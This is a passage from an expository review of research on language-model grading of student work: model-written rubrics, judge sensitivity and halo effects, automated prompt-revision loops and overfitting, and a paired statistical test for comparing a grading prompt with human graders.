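In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, to write an analytic rubric for each of 12 middle-school science questions. One question, which closely resembles the dye question, asked pupils to explain what happens to water and dye particles when a coloured sweet goes into cold, room-temperature and hot water. The experts' rubric for this question has four rules: the particles move faster in hotter water, the pupil's key identifies the particles, the key also identifies their motion, and the answer is a meaningful sentence.

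The researchers counted a generated rule as a match if its text was similar enough to an expert rule. They calculated precision, the share of generated rules that matched, and recall, the share of expert rules that the model found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. If a model wrote five rules and three of them matched three of the four expert rules, precision would be 0.60, recall 0.75 and F1 0.67.

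F1 reached 0.75 at best, though the text similarity test can miss real matches. In a question about air inside a ball, the expert rule was that the particles move faster when warm. The test rejected Mixtral's rule that they move slower when cold, although the physics is equivalent. A teacher might still want the expert version, because a pupil who can describe the cold ball may not understand the warm one. Other expert rules, such as the one about a meaningful sentence, are conventions that nobody could infer from the question.

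Adding graded student answers to the prompt cut F1 from 0.66 to 0.35. Mixtral then tended to write rules that listed things to mention, such as the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating, without requiring the pupil to explain how heat changes their motion. Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, describes a related fault as "over-inferring" in the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025). A pupil mentions a rise in temperature, and the model infers that the pupil knows the particles speed up, as in the over-charitable reading of the dye answer. However, the paper's case studies examine only the rules that Mixtral wrote, so they don't show how often it gave pupils too many marks in this way.

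The same limit applies to the whole method, because Mixtral wrote its rubrics before marking any work. The rubrics show which criteria it would list, but it may use others when it marks.

To test how rubrics affect marking, Wu and colleagues had Mixtral grade 100 answers to each question with different rubrics. Without an analytic rubric, it chose the right level for 33.5 per cent of answers, about the same as guessing among three levels. Accuracy rose to about 50 per cent with the experts' rubric and 55 per cent with the best generated one. The researchers conclude that bringing a model's criteria closer to the human ones makes its marking more accurate. The prompting methods that produced closer matches did generally lead to more accurate marking.

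The 55 per cent complicates this conclusion. If matching the experts' rubric were all that mattered, that rubric itself should have produced the best marks. Wu and colleagues suspect that Mixtral found it easier to follow rules written in its own style. Chance may also have contributed, since a lead of four points on 1,200 answers is only about twice its standard error. The generated rubric was also not independent of the experts, because its prompt contained their holistic rubric for the question and their analytic rubrics for other questions. The result is a reason to try rewording a teacher's criteria, but not to let a model replace them.

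Later work also suggests that a rubric's resemblance to human ones is an imperfect guide to how well it works. In *RubricRAG* (2026), a model given a few sample rubrics wrote rubrics that looked more like human ones and produced an average score close to the average under human rubrics. But individual scores correlated with those from human rubrics about as well as they had without the samples.

### Rubrics written by newer models

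Mixtral is far behind current models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on student work with a newer one. The nearest later test, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses AI-written answers. Judges (models that evaluate other models' output) had to pick the answer that people had preferred in each of 1,147 pairs. Experts had written two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each judge got right.

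| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The scores without a rubric are low partly because the researchers chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Even so, the human rubric helped every judge far more than its own rubric did.

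Zhang and colleagues also found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria, and that more than half of the generated criteria matched no human one. One task asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the answer to state that this is impossible. The model's rubric instead required particular programming tools, and the judge using it preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

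These models could apply most criteria once someone had written them down, but they often failed to think of the criteria themselves. This is consistent with the Georgia result, where the best generated rubric had drawn on a human one. A poor rubric can also be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones fell from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent when it was given naively generated rubrics.

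### Reversing a criterion

Another way to test whether a model applies a criterion is to reverse the criterion and see whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with clinician-written criteria for a good reply. The judge, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B, assessed 1,000 replies from each of two other small models, Gemma and Llama, once against an original criterion and once against a reversed one. A fourth model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand.

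| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

When the judge failed, it nearly always rejected both a criterion and its opposite rather than accepting both, and some of those rejections may have been correct. Suppose a criterion requires the reply to state the right starting dose. If the reversed version requires only that the reply not state the right dose, every reply meets exactly one of the two. But if the reversed version requires the reply to state a wrong dose, a reply that mentions no dose meets neither. The published failure rates of 83 and 68 per cent therefore probably overstate how often the judge ignored the criterion.

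A second experiment partly avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the reply. Mistral wrote pairs of replies, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen accepted the first and rejected the second in 38 per cent of 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44 per cent, and reversed the verdicts in 18 per cent. A habit of answering "not met" cannot explain the reversed verdicts. Either Qwen often misjudged whether a reply met the criterion, or Mistral's replies often failed to meet or violate it as intended, despite the researchers' manual check.

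Random variation may account for some of the changed verdicts in both experiments. The researchers used a fairly high temperature and did not measure how often Qwen changed its verdict when nothing else had changed.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the criterion without the reply. Its balanced accuracy was 0.80 or higher, where guessing would give 0.50. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the wording biased the judge. The reversal experiments provide better evidence, but only about one small judge.

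### How far stronger models respond to changes

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran a related test on seven judges, including GPT-5.4. They reversed the numbering of the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", then converted the scores back. If a judge ignored the labels and gave every good answer a 5, those scores would convert to 1. The researchers also ran the original scale twice to measure random variation.

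On a set of news summaries scored from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 gave the same score 86 per cent of the time when the researchers repeated the original scale and 82 per cent when they reversed it. The figures were 98 and 81 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, and 90 and 65 per cent for the older GPT-4o mini. Reversing a ten-point scale lowered GPT-5.4's agreement more, by 15.5 percentage points.

The stronger judges used the labels, since they kept most of their performance when the labels were reversed. But the test does not show that they would follow a reversed criterion. Reversing the numbers does not change which answers are excellent, so a judge could pass by scoring general quality and ignoring the specific criterion.

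Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested sensitivity to a particular criterion by editing the text being graded. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the correct verdict, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of those that should have.

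Both figures are necessary because a grader could be perfectly steady by giving everyone the same mark, or catch every important edit by changing its mark after any edit. The balance between them also depends on the cut-offs between verdicts. Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs that kept each judge steady at least 90 per cent of the time, and different ones could have made the judges more responsive but less steady. Some judges may also have detected an edit but not given it enough weight to change the verdict.

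Testing only whether marks stay steady when an answer's phrasing changes can make a grader look fairer than it is. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), informal language and non-native phrasing lowered the essay marks given by two open-weight models but had little effect on their mathematics marks. However, the mathematics marks had almost no correlation with human ones, probably because the models gave most answers nearly full marks whatever their quality.

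### Halo effects

An analytic rubric is useful only if the grader judges each criterion separately. A halo effect occurs when the grader's overall impression influences all the scores. For example, a pupil who argues well but spells badly might receive a middling score for both. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of this effect in human ratings from as early as 1920.

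High correlations between the scores do not prove a halo effect, because strong writers tend to do well on most criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses a statistical model to allow for this. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on five criteria, three times each. The statistical model, known as a many-facet Rasch model, predicts each score from

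$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that grader $j$ gives essay $n$ level $k$ on criterion $d$. The other terms are the essay's quality $\theta_n$, the grader's severity $\alpha_j$, the difficulty of the criterion $\delta_d$, a small effect for each repetition $\rho_r$, and the difficulty of reaching level $k$ from the level below, $\tau_k$. The gap between the actual score and the prediction is the residual. If a grader who scores an essay's grammar unexpectedly high also tends to score its argument unexpectedly high, the residuals correlate, and the study uses the average of these correlations as its measure of halo.

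The language models' halo values averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human graders had values of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. Under a rule fixed in advance, the language models narrowly qualified as showing more halo than the humans, but they had scored different essays in a different language with a different rubric.

The result reversed in a fairer comparison, in which 11 of the language models scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the human graders, and the study estimated the models' and humans' halo effects together.

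| | Essay set 7 | Essay set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, range | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |
| Language models, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| The two human graders | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures rose sharply even though the human scores had not changed. One likely reason is that the calculation included 11 language models and only two humans, so each essay's estimated quality mostly reflects the models' scores. A human who rates an essay higher than the models do will then have high residuals on every criterion, which looks like halo even if the human judged each criterion separately. The study treats the comparison with humans as unresolved, and this problem is a good reason to do so.

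Halo seems to depend partly on the prompt. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call, their median halo on 125 of the Brazilian essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with five of the six models showing a drop. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because each separate call adds its own random variation, which weakens correlations between scores.

Scoring each criterion separately can reduce halo without improving the marks, but *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models scoring this way also tended to agree better with human graders on graduate students' academic English. Separate scores may still not reflect the intended criteria. For example, a model could judge organisation by the number of paragraphs and vocabulary by the length of the words, producing two independent scores that both depart from the rubric.

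### When the overall mark does not follow from the criteria

When a model gives both criterion scores and an overall verdict, researchers can check how well the scores predict the verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) defines schematic adherence as the share of the variance in a model's overall verdicts that its criterion scores can predict. The share ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. A low value means that the overall verdict depends mostly on something other than the criterion scores, which may include random variation.

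High schematic adherence is harder to interpret, because a halo effect would also produce it. Some teachers told Sadler that they chose a grade first and then adjusted the criterion scores to fit. Their schematic adherence would be very high, even though the criteria had not determined the grade.

Similar written explanations are also only modest evidence that a model and a human apply the same criteria, since a model can write a plausible justification for a mark it reached in another way. In the KAUST exam, some answers were scored zero even though the explanations listed marks the student had earned. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) measures how similar the explanations of models and humans are, as well as how well their scores agree, which can reveal cases where two graders give the same score for apparently different reasons.

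Zhang and colleagues found comparable contradictions even when judges had the human rubric. In one case, a criterion required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge chose between them based on a point about healthy drinking habits that was not in the rubric. The first judge identified the right criterion and applied it correctly, so clearer wording alone would probably not have changed the verdict. The prompt might instead need to state that any answer failing this requirement must be rejected.

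## Rewriting the prompt to match human graders

If new wording in a prompt removes a disagreement between a model and human graders, the old wording was at least part of the cause. The new wording may supply a rule that the prompt lacked, or it may only offset a tendency of the model, as the strict preamble did for some models on KAUST's introductory AI exam. Several research teams have automated the search for better wording. Their results are mixed and seem to depend largely on which marks the search learns from.

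### The revision loop

Most of these systems repeat the same steps. Suppose teachers give 1 point to answers to the dye question that say hot water "moves more", and the model gives them 2. A program has the model grade a sample that the teachers already marked, picks out the answers on which the marks differ, and asks a language model for a rule that would explain the teachers' marks. The language model might propose that "moves more" does not count as "moves faster". The program adds this rule to the rubric, has the model grade a second marked sample (the validation set), and keeps the rule if agreement has improved. After the last round, the researchers test the rubric on held-out answers.

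Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of this loop in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*. In each of ten rounds, a model scored ten essays, compared its explanations with the human scores, and rewrote the rubric. The researchers kept the new version if it raised the QWK on 100 other essays. Each cell gives the QWK on held-out essays before and after revision.

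| Starting rubric | School essays, six levels | English learners' essays, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.17, 0.48 | 0.57, 0.64 |
| Simplified official rubric | 0.33, 0.41 | 0.59, 0.58 |
| Full official rubric | 0.26, 0.46 | 0.58, 0.56 |

The one-line rubric was only an instruction to rate the content from 1 to 6, yet after revision it did better than the official rubric. So the human scores must have contained information that the official text did not convey to the model. Some of that information may only have been about how to use the scale. Revision helped four of the five models on the school essays but only two on the learners' essays.

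An earlier system used the graders' reasons as well as their marks. In *Grade Like a Human*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024) had people score a small sample of answers from a Hong Kong operating-systems course and explain their scores. The sample was chosen to reflect the spread of marks in the class. A model then used the scores and explanations to revise the rubric over several rounds. Grading with the revised rubric gave a lower mean absolute error than grading with the teaching assistants' own detailed rubric on all six questions, though the improvement ranged from 0.05 to 3.59 points. Each question had only 40 answers, and the sample seems to have come from the same 40 that the researchers used to measure the error, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

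On a public set of short computer-science questions, however, the rubrics generated by the same method raised the error on five of six questions compared with a reference answer alone. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model already knew enough to grade these simpler questions and that detailed rules constrained it. Alternatively, the rules may have introduced deductions that the human graders never made, since the data set comes without grading criteria.

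### Repairing one kind of error at a time

An answer marked too high and an answer marked too low may call for opposite changes to the rubric. Chu, Li and colleagues argue in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* (EDM 2026) that a model asked to fix both errors at once tends to write vague rules. Their method, CARO, separates the errors with a confusion matrix, which counts how often the grading model gave each score to answers at each human-assigned score. In their example, graders gave scores from 0 to 2 to mathematics teachers' analyses of a pupil's reasoning.

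| Human level | Model gave 0 | Model gave 1 | Model gave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 25 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

All 42 errors are too generous, and 25 of them are 0s that the model marked as 1s. A round of CARO then proceeds as follows:

1. The model grades a batch of answers similar to those it found hardest in the previous round, and the program ranks the kinds of error by frequency.
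2. For each of the four most frequent kinds, a language model reads the misgraded answers and the grader's reasoning, along with borderline answers that the grader got right. It then writes a diagnosis. In the example, the grader had taken phrases such as "some understanding" as evidence of analysis.
3. A further call turns the diagnosis into two or three rules, such as giving 0 to a vague acknowledgement with no detail from the pupil's work. The prompt for this call also lists the other kinds of error, so that the new rules do not make them worse.
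4. Another call merges the rules into a single set, ranks them, and specifies which rule applies when two conflict.
5. The program tests the separate and merged versions and carries the best four forward, with a bonus for versions that address different errors.

After at most six rounds, the program chooses the version with the highest Cohen's kappa on the validation set. About 93 per cent of the chosen versions targeted a single kind of error, so the merging step rarely produced the best rubric.

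Chu and colleagues compared CARO with the unrevised expert rubric and with GradeOpt, an earlier method that learns from all the errors together. GPT-4o mini did the grading in all three cases. Each cell shows accuracy followed by kappa on held-out answers.

| Data set | Expert rubric | GradeOpt | CARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school physics, 11 yes-or-no criteria | 0.58, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.90, 0.55 |
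| Teacher education, 8 tasks | 0.51, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.44 | 0.72, 0.53 |
| Elementary science, 5 tasks | 0.44, 0.14 | 0.71, 0.54 | 0.73, 0.59 |

CARO had the best averages on every data set, but GradeOpt had already achieved most of the improvement in kappa. Learning from marked answers seems to matter more than separating the errors. CARO was also cheaper, at about $2 per task compared with $5.

The accuracy figures for physics overstate how well the model agrees with human graders. On the ninth criterion, accuracy rose from 0.15 to 0.90 while kappa stayed around zero. Human graders probably gave nearly all the answers the same label, and the revised prompt led the model to give that label to almost every answer.

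### How one correction can cause another error

One of the elementary science tasks is to explain how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full explanation has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, reflects off it, enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two steps deserves a 2, and an answer with none deserves at most a 1. The grader initially scored 24 answers as 1 when they deserved a 2, because it penalised the missing steps.

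CARO added a rule that one correct step is enough for a 2. These errors fell from 24 to 4, but the grader then gave a 2 to nine answers that deserved a 1. A second rule, that vague statements about "seeing" do not count as a step, cut the new errors to five without bringing back the old ones. Overall, kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55. As the paper describes the scale, the first rule mostly restates what a 2 already meant. The existing rule may not have been explicit enough for the model, which is a different problem from a missing convention.

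Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RubricWorld*, count the wrong decisions each edit corrects separately from the right ones it spoils, because a single accuracy figure would hide this kind of exchange. In one illustration, they made the same edit to two versions of an essay rubric that had nearly equal accuracy and differed only in an earlier edit. It corrected 41 decisions and spoiled 10 with the first version, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 with the second. A rule that improves grading with one department's prompt could therefore worsen it with another's.

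Their system learns from past edits to predict the effect of a new one, then tests the most promising edit on fresh marked answers before accepting it. With GPT-5 mini on American school essays, it raised accuracy from 18 per cent with the original rubric to 47 per cent, while three other automatic methods, including GradeOpt, reached only 21 to 24 per cent. A grader that gave every essay a 3 would have been right 37 per cent of the time. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the new system fell slightly short of that, at 35 per cent. Learning from human marks does not guarantee an improvement, since GradeOpt left Llama less accurate than the original rubric on two of the three data sets.

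### Extracting the parts of an answer before scoring

A prompt can also change the grading procedure while keeping the rubric's text. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2026) splits grading into two model calls. The first lists the parts of the answer that the rubric covers, using a template the researchers wrote by hand for each rubric. The second assigns the mark from this list, the rubric and the original answer.

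One question asks which plastic stretched most and how to improve the experiment. A valid conclusion earns 3 points with two improvements and 2 points with one. A student concluded that plastic B stretched most and proposed stating the type of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The first call recorded a valid conclusion but only one improvement, the weight, and the second call gave a 2. Naming the plastic may or may not count as an improvement. The extraction step settled this before scoring began, so the template needs the same detailed rulings as a rubric. A teacher can at least see from the list where the decision was made.

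The table gives the QWK with a single scoring call, then with AutoSCORE.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.53, 0.50 |
| Biology | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.09, 0.06 | 0.70, 0.66 |
| English | 0.54, 0.63 | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.43, 0.58 |

Agreement rose in nine of the twelve comparisons. The gains were most consistent on the English questions and the essays, whose rubrics have four or five components. Both Llama models did worse on biology, where the rubric only requires counting key elements. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most, but this is partly because they report percentage gains, which look larger from a low starting point. In absolute terms, the 70B model gained 0.15 on the essays and the 8B model only 0.06.

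With the single-call prompt, the model gave a score directly, whereas AutoSCORE had it write out evidence first. Comparing AutoSCORE with a prompt that has the model reason before scoring would show how much the rubric-based template adds.

### When a single rubric prompt did better

RAND, an American research institute, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in April 2026. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues recommend putting the whole rubric in one prompt and using more complex methods only when there is evidence that they help with the task.

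Their main result is a reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points in normalised error (the MAE as a share of the scale) with the single prompt. This measures the advantage of stronger models rather than the effect of the prompt, because the comparison was with weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and an older open model called Prometheus, that received the same kind of single prompt.

The table compares prompting methods on the same model, GPT-4.1, and gives the error for each as a percentage of the scale. "Split" means grading criteria or items separately and combining the results, "rewritten" means that a model expanded the rubric without seeing human marks, and "optimised" means that a program called DSPy searched for better wording.

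| Work graded | Single rubric | Split | Rewritten | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| AI answers on biology | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| AI replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |

The single prompt was best or nearly best in every row, though there were exceptions among the other models. On the biology answers, which had up to 22 items to check, grading each item separately helped three of the five models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 26 to 16 per cent. This fits the AutoSCORE results for rubrics with several components.

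Some of the optimised prompts seem to have failed outright. On the DNA tasks, four different models had exactly the same error, 18.8 per cent, which suggests they all returned the same marks, perhaps one constant mark. A failure like this is little evidence of whether better wording exists.

### Why the findings differ

The studies gave their systems very different marks to learn from.

| Study | Student work tested | Marks used to revise the prompt |
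|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | Essays | 200 human-marked essays |
| Xie and colleagues | Computer-science answers | A small human-marked sample per question |
| Chu and colleagues | Short answers in physics, science and teacher education | About 140 to 300 human-marked answers per question, plus a validation set |
| Wang and colleagues | Short answers and essays | None (hand-written templates) |
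| Dev and colleagues | Essays | Synthetic answers with model-assigned scores |

Dev and colleagues at RAND had GPT-4.1 write answers intended to deserve particular scores. A second model, o4-mini, confirmed the scores before an expert looked the answers over. DSPy then searched for prompt wording that reproduced these scores. Such a search can fit the prompt to the way language models apply the scores, but it is unlikely to find a convention that only the human graders share. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts overfitted to the synthetic answers. Their results are a good reason not to optimise a prompt without real marked work, but they are weaker evidence against using such work to revise a prompt.

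The graders also differed in how closely they matched humans before the prompts were revised. With the expert rubric, the grader in the CARO study agreed with humans only slightly better than chance (average kappa 0.22). GPT-4.1's initial error on RAND's essays was only about two-thirds of a mark on a scale from 1 to 6, which left less for a revision to fix.

Splitting an essay rubric gave conflicting results with the same model. GPT-4o's QWK rose from 0.25 to 0.34 with AutoSCORE, but in RAND's test its error rose from 11.9 to 15.5 per cent of the scale. The essays came from different collections, but how the parts were recombined may also matter. AutoSCORE's second call receives the whole essay and the official rubric, so it can correct a poor extraction. RAND's method computed a weighted sum of scores on model-written criteria, with weights tuned on 85 synthetic answers. Sadler's objection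 to combining judgements by a fixed formula applies more directly to RAND's method.

### Overfitting to a small marked sample

A revised prompt overfits when it suits the particular answers used to develop it and does worse on new ones. The danger is greatest when a program tries many versions on few answers. With 25 validation answers and a true accuracy of 70 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

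$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{25}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points. If ten prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of them would look about 14 points better than it really was. Prompts tested on the same answers share many of their errors, so the real exaggeration is usually smaller. Still, the validation sets in the CARO study had only about 20 to 43 answers per question, and the 27 prompts in the psychology experiment changed places from one university to another on samples of similar size.

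*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gives an example from a different task, checking whether a source supports a claim. Two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples, but 24 examples were too few to show which prompt was better. On 120 held-out examples, their accuracy differed by more than 8 percentage points.

Testing every edit on the same validation answers causes a related problem, because the program gradually selects edits that happen to suit those answers. Pu and colleagues avoid this by using new answers in each round, which requires many more answers. They set aside 1,500 for this purpose in their essay experiments, and few courses could supply that many.

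Even a real improvement on held-out work does not prove that the program found the graders' rule. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar loops on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, but deliberately supplied wrong answers as feedback. Test accuracy was not significantly lower than with correct feedback, though the experiments could have missed a small drop. The loops had probably learned general advice, such as how to lay out the reasoning.

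One successful prompt for the logic puzzles said that a definite answer always existed. This was false, but "unknown" was so rarely correct that accuracy rose. The grading equivalent would be a rule against full marks on an exam where few students earn them. The ninth physics criterion in the CARO study may be a similar case. A researcher could check for such effects by running the loop again with the human marks shuffled among the answers. If agreement improves nearly as much as it did with the real marks, the revised prompt contains little about why particular answers earned their marks.

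### Copying the graders' mistakes

The loop treats every human mark as correct, so it can turn a grader's error into a rule. Looking for repeated patterns, as CARO does, protects somewhat against random slips, because one tired misjudgement is unlikely to recur 24 times. But it doesn't protect against a bias that the graders share. If they all favour long essays, the program may add a rule that a top mark requires several developed paragraphs. Agreement would then improve on the held-out essays too, because the same graders marked them with the same bias.

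A rubric revised this way can drift from the official one even as its agreement with human graders improves. The first rule added for the falcon question gave a 2 for one correct step, provided the answer contained no entirely irrelevant information. The official scale has no such condition, so an answer with a correct step and an irrelevant remark should still earn a 2. The condition might reflect how the human graders marked, or the language model might have invented it.

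A teacher who reads the new rule can ask the graders about it and delete the condition if nobody defends it. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this because it leaves no written rule to inspect, though Habibullah and colleagues used it to match human marks closely. Having a second person mark the disputed answers can also catch one grader's mistakes before they become rules.

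## How to test a grading prompt against a human rubric

Before using an automated grader, a course team needs to know whether its grading prompt, used with a particular model, produces marks close to those its own graders would give. Most of the work in checking this is human marking. A reasonable plan is for two people to mark about 150 scripts independently and for a third to mark some of them.

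### Double-marking a sample

The sample should cover the whole scale, because a random one may contain little weak or outstanding work. Corsi and colleagues drew their calibration set at random within each university, and by chance it included none of the five Thirds from Cambridge. A team can avoid this by sorting scripts into bands and drawing some from each.

A quick read or earlier coursework is a better basis for sorting scripts into bands than one grader's marks. If the team picks scripts because a grader gave them very low marks, some will be ones the grader marked too harshly, and the machine will seem to over-mark them. A sample spread evenly over the scale contains more extreme work than the class does, so an estimate of the typical error should weight each band by its share of the class.

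The two graders work without seeing each other's marks or the machine's. The average distance between their marks is the human baseline, which the team should calculate for the whole exam, for each question and for each pair of graders. Before calculating it, the team should check for entry errors. In KAUST's second exam, on machine learning, nine of the 1,038 records had a zero from one grader and a real mark from the other.

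### Choosing the prompt

The team then splits the scripts, perhaps into a calibration set of 50 for choosing the prompt and a held-out set of 100 for testing it. Both sets need scripts from every band, and all work by one student should stay in the same set. Any marked examples in the prompt should come from the calibration set. In some of their runs, Habibullah and colleagues tested models on a class that included the five students whose answers served as examples. That overlap makes little difference among 570 students but might affect the results in a test set of 100.

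The test should include some prompts that instructors wrote, since instructors will probably edit the prompt once it is in use. Habibullah and colleagues recommend this because a test with only their neutral prompt would have missed the damage the strict one did. If several instructors each turn the same rubric into a prompt, the spread of marks shows how much a student's mark depends on who wrote the prompt. Fifty scripts are too few to rank many similar prompts, so the test should compare a few clearly different ones. When two are nearly tied, the one closer to the rubric is the safer choice.

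### The paired test

Measuring the machine's mean absolute error (MAE) from the average of two human marks and comparing it with the human baseline favours the machine, as it did on KAUST's computer-vision exam. The paired test used there compares the machine with each grader separately. For script $i$, with human marks $h_{i1}$ and $h_{i2}$ and machine mark $m_i$, it calculates

$$d_i = \frac{|m_i - h_{i1}| + |m_i - h_{i2}|}{2} - |h_{i1} - h_{i2}|$$

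For each script, $d_i$ is the machine's average distance from the two human graders minus the distance between those graders. The team averages $d_i$ over the held-out scripts and calculates a 95 per cent interval. If the whole interval is below zero, the machine agrees with the human graders better than they agree with each other, and if the whole interval is above zero, it agrees with them less well than they agree with each other.

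On the computer-vision exam, GPT-5.5 with the neutral prompt had an MAE of 2.43 points, lower than the human baseline of 2.61. But its average $d$ was +0.19, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.41, so the paired test gives no evidence that it was better than a human grader. Gemini 3 Flash passed clearly, with an average $d$ of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.36). These intervals come from 570 scripts; with 100, they would extend about 0.4 to 0.5 points on either side of the average.

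An interval that contains zero may only mean that the sample is small, though it is often described as parity. The team should decide in advance how much worse than a human the automated grader may be, and check that the upper end of the interval is below that limit.

An invented example with four scripts shows what the average can hide.

| Script | First human | Second human | Machine | $d$ | Machine minus human average |
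|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

On script 2, the only one on which the humans agreed, the machine's mark was two points too high. The average $d$ still looks like parity, at −0.125, because script 3 cancels this out. The humans were four points apart on script 3, so any machine mark from 4 to 8 would have given −2, which makes that result weak evidence of how well the machine marks.

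The team can check the interval first. Here it runs from about −2.8 to 2.5, which rules out almost nothing. The second check is the signed bias, which is +0.875, so the machine is marking high. The team can then look separately at scripts on which the humans were close. On scripts 2 and 4, where they differed by at most one point, the average $d$ is +0.75. The team can also count how often the machine's mark falls outside the range of the two human marks. It fell above that range on scripts 1 and 2, and never below it.

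Finally, someone who doesn't know the other marks should mark script 2. If the third mark is also 5, the team can check whether the machine over-marks similar scripts too. If it is 7, the first two graders may have shared a mistake, which the paired test cannot detect because it measures agreement and not correctness.

The test is also too easy to pass when human marks are unreliable. Suppose both graders' marks follow a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation $s$, and correlate at $r$. The graders will differ by $2s\sqrt{(1-r)/\pi}$ on average. A machine that gave every script the average mark would differ from each grader by $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$ on average, which is less than the graders differ from each other whenever $r$ is below 0.5. Dracup and Laming found some correlations below 0.5 between British university markers. A team should therefore run the test on this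 constant mark as well, because a pass by the machine means very little if the constant mark also passes.

### Errors by score level, criterion and grader

A single average can also hide harm to particular students. On the computer-vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite's errors were similar in size with the strict and lenient prompts, but its marks averaged 5.4 points too low with the strict prompt and 4.0 points too high with the lenient one. The team should report bias and mean absolute error together for each band of marks and each criterion.

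Double marking makes score compression easier to measure, because the second human's marks show how much of the shrinkage any second grader would produce. Suppose the scripts that the first grader marked below 50 average 45 from that grader, 49 from the second grader and 57 from the machine. If the two humans are equally severe overall, chance explains about 4 of the machine's 12 extra points, and the other 8 are evidence of compression. The team can then swap the human graders' roles and repeat the calculation. They can also use a Bland–Altman plot, as Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues did for the Linux exam. It plots the gap between the human and machine marks against their average, which shows whether the gap changes along the scale.

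Comparisons get harder when graders mark different scripts, because a low average could come from a severe grader or from weaker students. A many-facet Rasch model, the kind used in the audit of Brazilian essays, separates the two. When two graders judge the same student on the same criterion, the other terms in its equation cancel out and leave only severity:

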